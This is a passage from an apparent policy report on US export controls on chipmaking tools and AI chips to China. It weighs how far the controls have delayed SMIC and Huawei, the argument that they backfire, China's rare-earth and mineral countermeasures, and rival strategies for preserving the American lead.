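Comparing SMIC with TSMC gives a rough idea of how much the controls have delayed SMIC's process technology. TSMC took about two years, from 2018 to 2020, to move from 7 nm to 5 nm production. SMIC's 7 nm chips were on sale by 2022, and more than four years later its best process in mass production is still about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC is therefore at least two years behind TSMC's pace. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because SMIC has less experience. But SMIC might have reached 7 nm sooner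 if the Dutch government had not blocked EUV sales in 2019.

A reasonable estimate is that the restrictions have delayed Chinese chip production by one to three years so far, probably mostly because of the EUV ban. The ban very likely slowed SMIC, because the company needs extra patterning without EUV. The length of the delay is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly SMIC would have learned to use EUV. The delay should grow for as long as SMIC lacks EUV machines.

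The tool controls probably had a smaller effect on how many AI processors China made in 2026, because SMIC had more capacity than the available HBM could support. Restrictions on memory-making tools may have slowed CXMT, but nobody has estimated by how much. CXMT was also new to HBM and would have needed time to learn to make it anyway.

The balance may change by 2028. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and divides the gap into the supply of usable memory and the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

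| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | About 200 times | About 100 times |

As Chinese HBM production grows, the performance of Huawei's processors becomes a more important limit, and the EUV ban mainly affects that performance. The ban cannot explain the whole ninefold difference. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest processors fits about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's best process, and much of the remaining difference comes from how the two companies design their processors and how much memory they give each one.

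## Whether restrictions speed up replacement and invite retaliation

The restrictions have probably delayed Chinese chip production by one to three years so far. Critics argue that the United States is paying for this delay by helping to create a Chinese toolmaking industry that will eventually need no imports. This is usually called the backfire argument, and it has four links:

1. A cut-off, or the fear of one, gives Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have.
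2. Fabs that have to use Chinese tools help the makers improve them.
3. American toolmakers lose sales and have less to spend on research.
4. Chinese tools become good enough to replace foreign ones, and the chokepoint disappears.

China can also retaliate by withholding minerals and parts that other countries need.

### Two CSIS studies of the same question

CSIS published two studies in November 2024 that reached nearly opposite conclusions. In the first, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) argue that Chinese fabs are "designing out" American tools, replacing them one for one with machines from China or third countries. Reinsch and colleagues received funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which both sell tools and would benefit from looser rules.

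Their main evidence comes from interviews. Some companies said officials were giving Chinese fabs a list of approved domestic suppliers to buy from, even when a foreign tool would give a better yield. American toolmakers said they had quickly lost sales to Japanese, Israeli and other foreign competitors, some of which advertised that their machines fell outside American law. An investor in the memory maker YMTC said the company preferred Chinese tools, then tools from any foreign country except the United States.

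The study's figures are weaker than its interviews. It reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of China's tool market nearly doubled, from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. The other CSIS study, by Gregory Allen, puts the 2023 share at 9.6 percent by value and cites an outside estimate of 15 percent. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang 2026) gives about 25 percent for 2024. The share is unlikely to have fallen from 40 to 25 percent while Chinese toolmakers' sales were booming, so the 40 percent figure probably measures something else.

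Allen used Chinese policy documents and company accounts to show that China's campaign for self-reliance began before the restrictions. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap set deadlines of 2025 for making immersion machines in China and 2030 for EUV machines. Washington did not act against either until years later. Research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015 and has grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. China also came to dominate industries that faced no export controls. Tesla, for example, trained Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors.

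Each study can answer only part of the question about cause. Interviews are the best evidence of why buyers switched, but they cannot show how many would have switched anyway, and sellers who have lost business may exaggerate the rules' role. The policy documents prove that the restrictions did not start the campaign, but do not show whether the restrictions accelerated it. The slower growth in research spending does not settle this either, because growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. Allen acknowledges that the data fit more than one explanation and accepts that the ZTE ban of 2018 and later restrictions made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more.

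YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American restrictions applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. YMTC was reacting to what had happened to other companies, so treating it more generously would probably not have changed its decision.

Both studies conclude that looser rules would not end China's effort to replace foreign tools. Reinsch and colleagues want Washington to stop adding restrictions that allies do not share. Allen thinks half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. These positions are compatible if allies can be persuaded to act, and much of the apparent disagreement is about what to do if they refuse.

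A later CSIS paper on China's localisation drive agrees with the critics. It argues that Beijing had urged companies to buy Chinese technology for decades with little success, and that the restrictions brought buyers and suppliers together. However, its evidence on lost American sales comes from the interviews by Reinsch and colleagues, so it is not independent on that point.

### China's rule on domestic equipment

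Beijing now requires chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, according to three unnamed sources in Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters story from 30 December. Officials have not published the rule, but in the months before the story they told companies seeking approval to build or expand fabs to prove compliance through their procurement tenders. They usually reject applications that fall short.

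Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese companies do not yet make everything those lines need. The requirement therefore affects older chips most, even though foreign tools for making them are often still legal to buy. It costs American, Japanese and European toolmakers sales, so being outside American law is no longer enough to keep a Chinese customer.

The same story contains some of the best evidence that fabs are helping Chinese toolmakers improve. A former employee of Naura said SMIC had preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the restrictions forced it to. SMIC is now testing Naura's etching tools on a 7 nm line. Naura has also developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam Research machines that Lam can no longer service.

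State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, but together they were worth only about 850 million yuan (roughly $120 million). That would buy one and a half immersion machines at $80 million each, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

The rule cannot explain much of the increase in Chinese toolmakers' market share in 2025, because officials had been applying it for only months and most toolmakers record a sale about a year after the order. Its effect should appear in the 2026 and 2027 figures, but will be hard to separate from that of other causes. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) credits AI investment and new memory fabs as well as import substitution, and *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) adds a worldwide shortage of tools.

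Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*, reports that YMTC plans to buy up to 70 percent of the tools for its fourth flash memory fab from Chinese suppliers, which is well above the minimum. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, cautions that advanced flash memory still depends on foreign tools. The remaining 30 percent may therefore take much longer to replace.

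Guaranteed demand also has a drawback for China. An official of a Chinese equipment association said in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that dozens of firms now make largely similar tools. They split customers, engineers and research money that a few stronger companies could have used better.

### What the restrictions cost American suppliers

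The most detailed study of American losses is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They used a database of business relationships to identify American companies that supplied Chinese organisations added to the Commerce Department's restricted lists. They compared those suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

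| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, over the 20 days after a listing | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employment | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared that these would resell to listed companies or be listed next. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies that already supplied them saw their revenue rise, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These findings support the first link of the backfire argument. McGuire, who favours stricter rules, holds that weaker allied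 restrictions shift market share away from American firms, and the findings also fit that view.

Crosignani and colleagues put the total loss in market value at $130 billion by multiplying the average loss of $857 million by the 156 affected suppliers. That average loss was 2.5 percent of market value, so the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, and a few very large companies may account for much of the total.

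These results may not hold for toolmakers. The sample covers every kind of American supplier to listed Chinese companies, and its share-price and accounting data end in 2022, when the broad tool restrictions were only months old. The estimates from company accounts also leave out 17 of the 156 suppliers, because investors had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Leaving them out could make the effects look larger, although Crosignani and colleagues found similar but less precise results with them included.

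The study does not measure research spending, so it cannot show whether lost sales weaken American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a separate CSIS analysis that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms.

Toolmakers' accounts show no fall in research spending either. In late 2022 Applied Materials, Lam and KLA warned investors that the new rules could cost them a combined $5 billion or so in revenue over the next year. But Chinese fabs bought so many unrestricted tools that, by Allen's count, the three companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Their combined research spending rose from about $5.5 billion in financial year 2022 to about $7 billion in financial year 2025. They might have spent more without the restrictions, but the third link of the argument has not held so far.

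The argument could still hold later. Some Chinese customers bought early, so those sales will be missing from later years. The toolmakers have also become more dependent on buyers that Beijing can direct. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each of the five largest toolmakers.

Toolmakers may make up lost Chinese sales elsewhere. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers and that it matters little to ASML which country makes them. If SMIC cannot make a chip, TSMC may buy the tools to make it instead. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers did not gain replacement customers, but that does not necessarily rule out replacement sales. TSMC, Samsung and Intel already buy from every large toolmaker, so extra orders from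 them would not add to the number of customers.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies to Macchiavelli, one of the New York Fed authors. It accepts that restrictions reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to competitors matters more. On that view, a sale Lam loses to Tokyo Electron does more harm than one nobody makes. SemiAnalysis goes further and calls the industry's claims of harm "far overblown".

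The clearest harm to the United States so far is in manufacturing. Allen found that the three companies' tool sales in China were 1.6 times all American tool exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The ratio rose because the companies increasingly supplied China from factories abroad.

### When a stricter rule can do worse

A strict restriction might provoke so much Chinese investment that a milder one would deny China more in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and co-authors in which very strict controls lead to innovation and lax ones to evasion, so the best policy is somewhere in between.

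This result depends on three assumptions: China tries harder to replace a tool as the restriction gets stricter, the extra effort produces a replacement much sooner, and loose rules leak more than strict ones. A much simpler model than Yoon's shows how much the result depends on the second.

Suppose a rule denies China a share s of the tools it wants until it can make its own. Without any restriction that would take T years, and a complete ban shortens the wait by a fraction r. Milder rules shorten it in proportion. The total denial, measured in years of a complete cut-off, is

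denial = s × T × (1 − r × s)

With T at 20 years, the results are:

| Effect of a complete ban | Denial if the rule covers half the tools | Denial if it covers all of them |
|---|---|---|
| China's own tool arrives after 15 years instead of 20 (r = 0.25) | 8.75 years | 15 years |
| China's own tool arrives after 5 years instead of 20 (r = 0.75) | 6.25 years | 5 years |

The denial is greatest when s equals 1 / (2r), so a milder rule is better only if a complete ban would cut the time to replacement by more than half. Even then, evasion weakens the case for the milder rule. If a third of the tools it covers reached China anyway, its 6.25 years of denial would fall to about 4.2, and the complete ban would be better.

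The value of r should depend on what was holding Chinese toolmakers back. Some Chinese etching tools were already good enough for TSMC, and their makers mainly lacked Chinese fabs willing to try them. A cut-off can solve that problem quickly, so r may well be above a half for ordinary etching and cleaning tools. A Wilson Center (2024) paper warns that American policy risks relying on "mirage" chokepoints, and these tools may well be examples.

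For EUV, the obstacle is mostly engineering. The Dutch sales ban began in 2019, and China is unlikely to make chips in volume with its own EUV machines before the mid-2030s, about 16 years later. If the ban more than halved the time China needed, China would otherwise have taken until after 2050. That is hard to believe, because in 2015 its government was already aiming for 2030. Without the ban, though, Chinese fabs with ASML machines would have had little reason to try a Chinese one.

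The simple model leaves out the cost to toolmakers and assumes that a year of denial is equally valuable whenever it comes. It also leaves out retaliation, which Yea (2024) models in *Export Controls Game* as a contest between American restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on raw materials.

### China's own chokepoints

China also has chokepoints, and the same tests apply to them. Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, describes Beijing's restrictions on critical minerals as part of a wider pattern in which each side has leverage over the other.

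| Test | Gallium and germanium | Medium and heavy rare earths | Nexperia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Radar and power chips; infrared lenses and optical fibre | Heat-resistant magnets; coatings inside etching chambers | Simple switches and diodes in most cars |
| Concentration | China makes about 98% of raw gallium and 60% of refined germanium | China does nearly all of the separation | A Chinese factory packages about 70% of them |
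| Likely time to replace | A few years | Several years or more | Months, while carmakers test other brands |
| Legal control | Export licences | Export licences | Export ban on one company's Chinese factory |
| Enforceability | Some leakage through third countries | Hard to trace inside finished goods | Easy, because the factory is in China |

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, weeks after the Dutch published their tool restrictions. It banned sales of both metals and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its restrictions. Germanium prices more than doubled, but the economic damage was small. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of its annual output. Both are by-products of refining other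 metals, so existing refineries outside China can produce more once prices are high enough.

Rare earths give China much more leverage. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths and magnets that contain them. These magnets may make up a tiny part of a car's price, but the motor does not work without them. Approvals were slow, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production lines.

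On 9 October 2025, ten days after the US affiliates rule extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much broader export controls on rare earths. They added five rare earths and covered certain foreign-made products, including magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The equivalent American threshold is normally 25 percent. Officials would also review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making chips at 14 nm and below, or the tools to make them. The rules closely resembled America's own controls on foreign-made goods, but targeted Western chipmakers. China suspended them under the October truce before the part covering foreign-made goods took effect.

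The Nexperia dispute showed that cheap chips can also be a chokepoint. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that was already on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American affiliates rule appeared, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's business decisions. China responded by stopping exports from the company's factory in Dongguan. Carmakers had few parts in reserve, and Honda cut production in North America. China began granting exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

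In April 2026 China's State Council added a more general power by issuing regulations on supply-chain security. The regulations allow ministries to investigate foreign governments and companies that discriminate against Chinese buyers or break off normal business with them, and to respond with trade and investment restrictions. If the MATCH Act led ASML to stop servicing Chinese fabs, ASML could therefore face penalties in China for obeying American law.

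What applies after November 2026 depends partly on whether Beijing has extended the truce:

| Chinese measure | Status after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force, with no end date |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 November 2026; applies again unless extended |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force; the truce did not suspend them |
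| Broader rare earth rules (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 November 2026; apply again unless extended |
| Supply-chain security regulations (April 2026) | In force |

Even if Beijing has extended both suspensions, it can still slow rare earth shipments by delaying licences. Such delays stopped carmakers' production lines in 2025.

### Whether this leverage has changed American decisions on tools

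The bans on gallium, germanium and antimony had no visible effect on American tool policy. Washington kept all of its December 2024 restrictions in place.

China's restrictions on rare earth exports have had more effect. They helped persuade Washington to drop its restriction on design software in July 2025, and then to suspend the affiliates rule for a year. Applied Materials had expected that rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2 percent, in its 2026 financial year, which gives an idea of the sales the suspension allowed to continue.

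Both concessions involved measures that were only weeks or months old. Washington has not given up its older restrictions on advanced tools in exchange for minerals, and the Dutch kept their limits on ASML throughout the Nexperia dispute. Rare earths have therefore made it harder to add restrictions but have not led to the removal of the main ones. They may also have deterred Washington from imposing some restrictions that it never announced, which would leave no public record. Congress seems less easily deterred, since it moved the MATCH Act into the defence bill despite Beijing's objections.

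The backfire argument also applies to China's leverage in rare earths. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. That gives an American supplier the protected demand that export restrictions gave Naura. Low Chinese prices were a large part of what kept competitors out, so government money should bring a replacement sooner in rare earths than in EUV lithography. But separating the heavy rare earths also takes experience that few companies outside China have, and new plants will need years to gain it.

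## Whether the restrictions preserve as large a lead as possible

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the broad chip restrictions, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This stated aim replaced a "sliding scale" approach, under which Washington tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies.

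Under a sliding scale, the limit on exports moves with the industry. When TSMC goes from 5 nm to 3 nm, officials can allow exports of tools for an older node, and the lead stays about the same. The October 2022 rules instead set a fixed limit at 16 or 14 nm for logic chips. If China could not get past that limit, it would fall further behind with every new generation.

Any restriction that slows China further serves Sullivan's aim, whatever its downsides, so the aim sets no limit on how far the restrictions should go. The Biden administration went much less far than it could have. McGuire, who worked on these policies in government, points out that the administration could have banned every tool containing any American technology, wherever it was made. It chose narrower restrictions and negotiated with allies instead.

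### What the Trump administration has kept

The second Trump administration has mostly kept the aim for tools. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the tool restrictions, although it later suspended the affiliates rule as part of the trade truce. For finished chips, it has gone back to something close to a sliding scale:

- April 2025: The Commerce Department requires licences for the H20, a processor that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Trump allows sales again within months.
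- December 2025: Trump allows Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.
- January 2026: The department publishes conditions for H200 sales. It had approved no exports by late February.
- November 2026: The department restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips that they rent in overseas data centres.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia has since moved to Blackwell and planned to follow it with Rubin in late 2026. Selling the H200 therefore keeps the United States about two generations ahead, the policy Sullivan rejected. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) describes serious failures in how officials vetted H200 buyers.

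Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, calls the November rule the biggest technology restriction of Trump's second term. The rule requires licences for five more countries with a high risk of diversion and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign fabs. The administration has therefore both loosened and tightened its chip rules within a year.

### Three different leads

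The United States has separate leads in manufacturing, computing power and AI models, and people who disagree about whether it is keeping its lead are often talking about different ones.

| Lead | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing node | SMIC and TSMC | At least six years |
| Annual chip production | Huawei and Nvidia | About 25 times |
| Largest data centre | Huawei's Horinger site and SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 14 times |
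| Total computing power | China and the United States | About 7 times |
| Ability of AI models | Leading Chinese and American labs | Six to nine months |

The six years run from 2020, when TSMC began using its 5 nm process. SMIC has still not matched that process's density in mass production. The node is an imperfect measure because a company can also fit more transistors into the same area by stacking them. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend processor with stacked logic in 2030.

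*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 113,000 Ascend processors. These are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper uses a count of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which processors were probably inside. Its 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

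Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Comparing single sites can exaggerate the gap between countries, though, because a country may spread its processors over many smaller data centres.

The figure for total computing power comes from the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). It is much smaller than the 25-fold production gap that *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates, because China also uses processors it did not make. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies also bought weaker Nvidia processors legally and rented better ones abroad.

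Tool restrictions mainly affect the gap in chip production. How much of that gap becomes a gap in usable computing power depends on how well the US controls finished chips.

Wang also estimates the lag for models. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026 that the lag was several months or more. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it may reach nine months.

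### Why the gap in models is only months

Part of the difference is a matter of units. A multiple can be converted into a delay if the frontier grows at a steady rate:

delay in years = ln(ratio) / ln(growth per year)

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). At that rate, a sevenfold gap is a delay of about 20 months. New production grows 2.5 times a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), so a 25-fold gap in production is a delay of about three and a half years.

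Twenty months is still two to three times as long as the lag in models, which is six to nine months. If a model's quality depended only on computing power, that lag would mean the US had only 1.8 to 2.4 times as much computing power as China. The actual gap in computing power is larger, and Chinese labs make up the remaining factor of roughly three to four in other ways.

Efficiency is one way Chinese AI developers could narrow the gap with American labs. They use mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text, and low-precision arithmetic, which lets a processor do more calculations per second. American labs can use these methods too, so efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese labs get more out of them or learn cheaply from other people's research.

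Another is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This costs much less than discovering how to produce those answers. But it requires a stronger model to copy, so it can keep a follower close to the leader but can't put it ahead. Anthropic, an American lab that competes with the Chinese ones, wants the US government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten restrictions on computing power.

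A lab can also concentrate its processors on one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export restrictions have less effect on a single training run than on a whole AI industry. Horinger would need 14 months to do the calculations that Colossus 2 could do in one, but a lab willing to wait can still finish. Waiting helps less when the lab has to serve millions of users or run hundreds of experiments at once. Rankings of the best models therefore miss much of the effect of a processor shortage.

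Some of the shortage would exist even without the restrictions. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### A lead as a race

Suppose the frontier grows 3.3 times a year and a follower starts seven times behind, or 20 months. A restriction then holds the follower's growth to two times a year for two years. The gap rises to

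7 × (3.3 / 2)² = 19 times

which is a delay of 30 months. Two years of restriction have bought ten extra months. How long that gain lasts depends on what each side does afterwards.

| After the restriction ends | Result |
|---|---|
| The follower matches the frontier's growth of 3.3 times a year | The follower stays 30 months behind |
| The follower grows 5 times a year | The gap is back to seven times after about 29 months |
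| The frontier slows to 1.5 times a year and the follower grows 3.3 times | The follower catches up after 3.7 years, instead of 2.5 without the restriction |

Even in the top row, where the gain is permanent, the follower still reaches every level, just ten months later than it otherwise would have. The bottom row could plausibly describe manufacturing nodes, because each generation is harder and more expensive than the last. If TSMC ran out of ways to shrink transistors, China would eventually catch up, and the EUV ban would only have delayed it.

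A temporary restriction gives a lasting advantage if the leader can use the extra time to do something the follower cannot undo. Rhodium Group discusses this possibility for AI, which companies already use to help build new models. At some point, models may be able to build their successors without human help. People disagree about whether that would give the leading country a decisive advantage or only be another step in gradual progress.

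In the race example, suppose that whoever crosses a certain level begins to grow tenfold a year, because AI improves its own software and better software is worth as much as extra chips. The leader pulls away until the follower crosses the same level. With a 20-month delay, the gap peaks at 10 to the power of 1.63, or about 43 times, and with a 30-month delay it peaks at almost 300 times. The extra ten months, which would matter little in steady growth, make the gap seven times larger.

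No one knows whether such a threshold exists. The case for maximal denial is much stronger if it does and AI reaches it before China can make chips in volume with its own EUV machines, which China will probably manage between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. If AI progress stays gradual for decades, even the EUV ban mostly delays China's advances.

### How chip sales affect the value of tool restrictions

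One year of chip sales to China could outweigh several years of tool restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the shipment would have 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

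The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a similar calculation for the B30A, a stronger processor that Nvidia might have sold to China. With no chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If Washington approved the B30A's export, the United States would add less than four times as much.

The Institute for Progress also argues that processors made for China take scarce memory and fab capacity away from American customers. That is probably true while suppliers can't meet demand, but it reduces the lead less than China's gain in processors does. Nvidia's estimated output in 2026 is 23 million H100 equivalents and China's is about 1.1 million, a ratio of 21. Adding three million H200s to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to 5.6. Subtracting the same amount from the American side lowers it further, to 4.9.

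Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 show how the two kinds of restriction work together. In its permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In its strict one, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rental and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American advantage in computing power, 2030 | Chinese chip production stays weak | Chinese chip production grows strongly |
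|---|---|---|
| Permissive chip policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict chip policy | 17 times | 5 times |

Tool restrictions aim to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. Under a strict chip policy, that would raise the American advantage from 5 to 17 times. Under a permissive one, it would raise the advantage only from 3 to 5 times, because Chinese companies could rent chips they cannot make. The tool restrictions would therefore add much more to the American advantage if Washington also controlled finished chips.

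The table also helps in judging the backfire argument. If a strict chip policy pushed Chinese production all the way from weak to strong, the advantage would be 5 times under either policy, and strictness would gain nothing. After only a partial shift, the strict policy would still leave a larger lead. These scenarios depend on uncertain forecasts of Chinese production, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

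### Which military uses need advanced chips

Most weapons do not need advanced chips. Sullivan's own speech, for example, describes Russia using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. China can already produce chips at the same nodes in large quantities.

| Military use | Chips it needs | Likely effect of a shortage of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance, radar and radios | Mostly older or specialised chips | Small |
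| Recognising targets on a drone | One modest processor per drone | Small |
| Simulating nuclear weapons and hypersonic flight | Thousands of fast processors | Slower or more expensive work |
| Training large AI models, or running many copies for cyber operations and intelligence | Tens of thousands of advanced processors or more | Large |

McGuire lists autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems as critical military uses of advanced chips. Simulation benefits from these chips, but a laboratory can often use more of an older processor instead and pay for the extra electricity. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American processors made at 7 to 14 nm, even though the laboratory had been on the Entity List since 1997. SMIC can now make chips at those nodes.

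Most publicly documented Chinese military purchases of AI chips are small. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk et al., CSET, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American designs. Reuters found in January 2024 that military bodies and state research institutes had bought restricted Nvidia processors in small batches. These records show that the military wants the chips, but not how many it has, because secret purchases would not appear in them.

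Evidence about the Chinese military's use of AI models is also thin. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with military links had adapted an early version of Meta's free Llama model. Triolo wrote in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* in early 2026 that there was no evidence of any military gaining a decisive new capability from generative AI, or of the Chinese lab DeepSeek directly supporting the government. An American official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was directly supporting the government. Anyone, including the Chinese military, can download DeepSeek's models, so the dispute matters less than it seems.

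The Chinese military would also be the last to run short of processors in a general shortage. If the military wanted 100,000 Ascend processors, Beijing could give it 7 percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output and leave civilian companies short. Restrictions could deny the military something important only if the most useful systems needed far more processors than that. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and cites forecasts that a single model will take millions by 2030. Horinger already has more than four times as many as GPT-4 took, but China could not easily supply millions for one model, even if the military had first claim on everything Huawei made.

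The military argument is therefore weak for today's weapons and much stronger for future AI systems that need enormous computing power, so it depends on the same uncertain forecasts as the argument about the race for better models.

### Rival strategies

McGuire, like Fedasiuk and Torres, wants to deny China as much chipmaking equipment as possible. McGuire calls tool restrictions the United States' most decisive leverage, because the country can withhold advanced chips only while China is unable to make them. Fedasiuk and Torres point to the older machines that let Huawei get around the EUV ban. The strategy all three favor fits Sullivan's aim best, but allies' refusal to cooperate would also weaken it most.

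In *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS describes the October 2022 rules as a bet that harming China's technology now is worth more than keeping leverage for later. She warns that chokepoints weaken over time and recommends prioritizing agreement with allied producers on the most important ones, especially where foreign firms could easily replace American suppliers. Her *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) counts the later deal with Japan and the Netherlands as a political success but only "a single tactical victory". Neither country matched all the American rules, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese fabs.

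Kilcrease and McGuire agree that restrictions need allies' support but disagree on how to get it. Kilcrease credits patient diplomacy and the goodwill Washington earned by working with allies on sanctions against Russia. McGuire would suspend allies' exemptions from American law until they adopt matching rules. Diplomacy produced the 2023 restrictions but has not closed the gaps in servicing and parts.

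Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour continuing to sell older chips to China. They argue that Chinese developers who rely on American processors and software will be slower to build alternatives, and that Washington keeps the option of cutting them off. This approach works better for chips than for chipmaking tools, because chip buyers soon need more, and each purchase may be a lost sale for Huawei.

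Beijing has already shown how it can weaken this strategy. According to Triolo, it probably told companies not to buy the H20 after American officials talked about keeping China "addicted". If Beijing can decide how many American chips enter the country, it can let in enough to relieve a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then gain computing power without becoming much more dependent.

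Triolo argues that the restrictions have grown to cover whole supply chains, although Sullivan's approach became known as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Triolo also argues that no one did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules. The 16 or 14 nm threshold was already out of date when officials set it, because leading chipmakers were producing at 7 and 5 nm. Triolo would move it to 3 or 2 nm, review it regularly with industry experts, and lift the restrictions on memory chips and the tools that make them.

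Regular reviews would help, because the aim of preserving as large a lead as possible has no stopping point, and each new rule should be tested for whether it does more good than harm. But a sliding scale suits chips much better than tools. Washington can approve the H200 and still refuse to sell newer processors, whereas the same EUV machine can make chips at 7, 5 and 3 nm, so a fab that bought one for 5 nm production could later use it for 3 nm. Lifting the memory restrictions would do harm sooner, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is probably the main limit on Huawei's output. Triolo's best reply is that memory is scarce worldwide, so the restrictions also raise costs for American data centres and computer makers.

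### Whether denial makes a war over Taiwan more likely

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, mostly in Taiwan. As long as China also buys advanced chips from Taiwan, a war over Taiwan would cut off its own supply. Critics of the restrictions argue that China has less to lose from a war if Washington cuts it off first.

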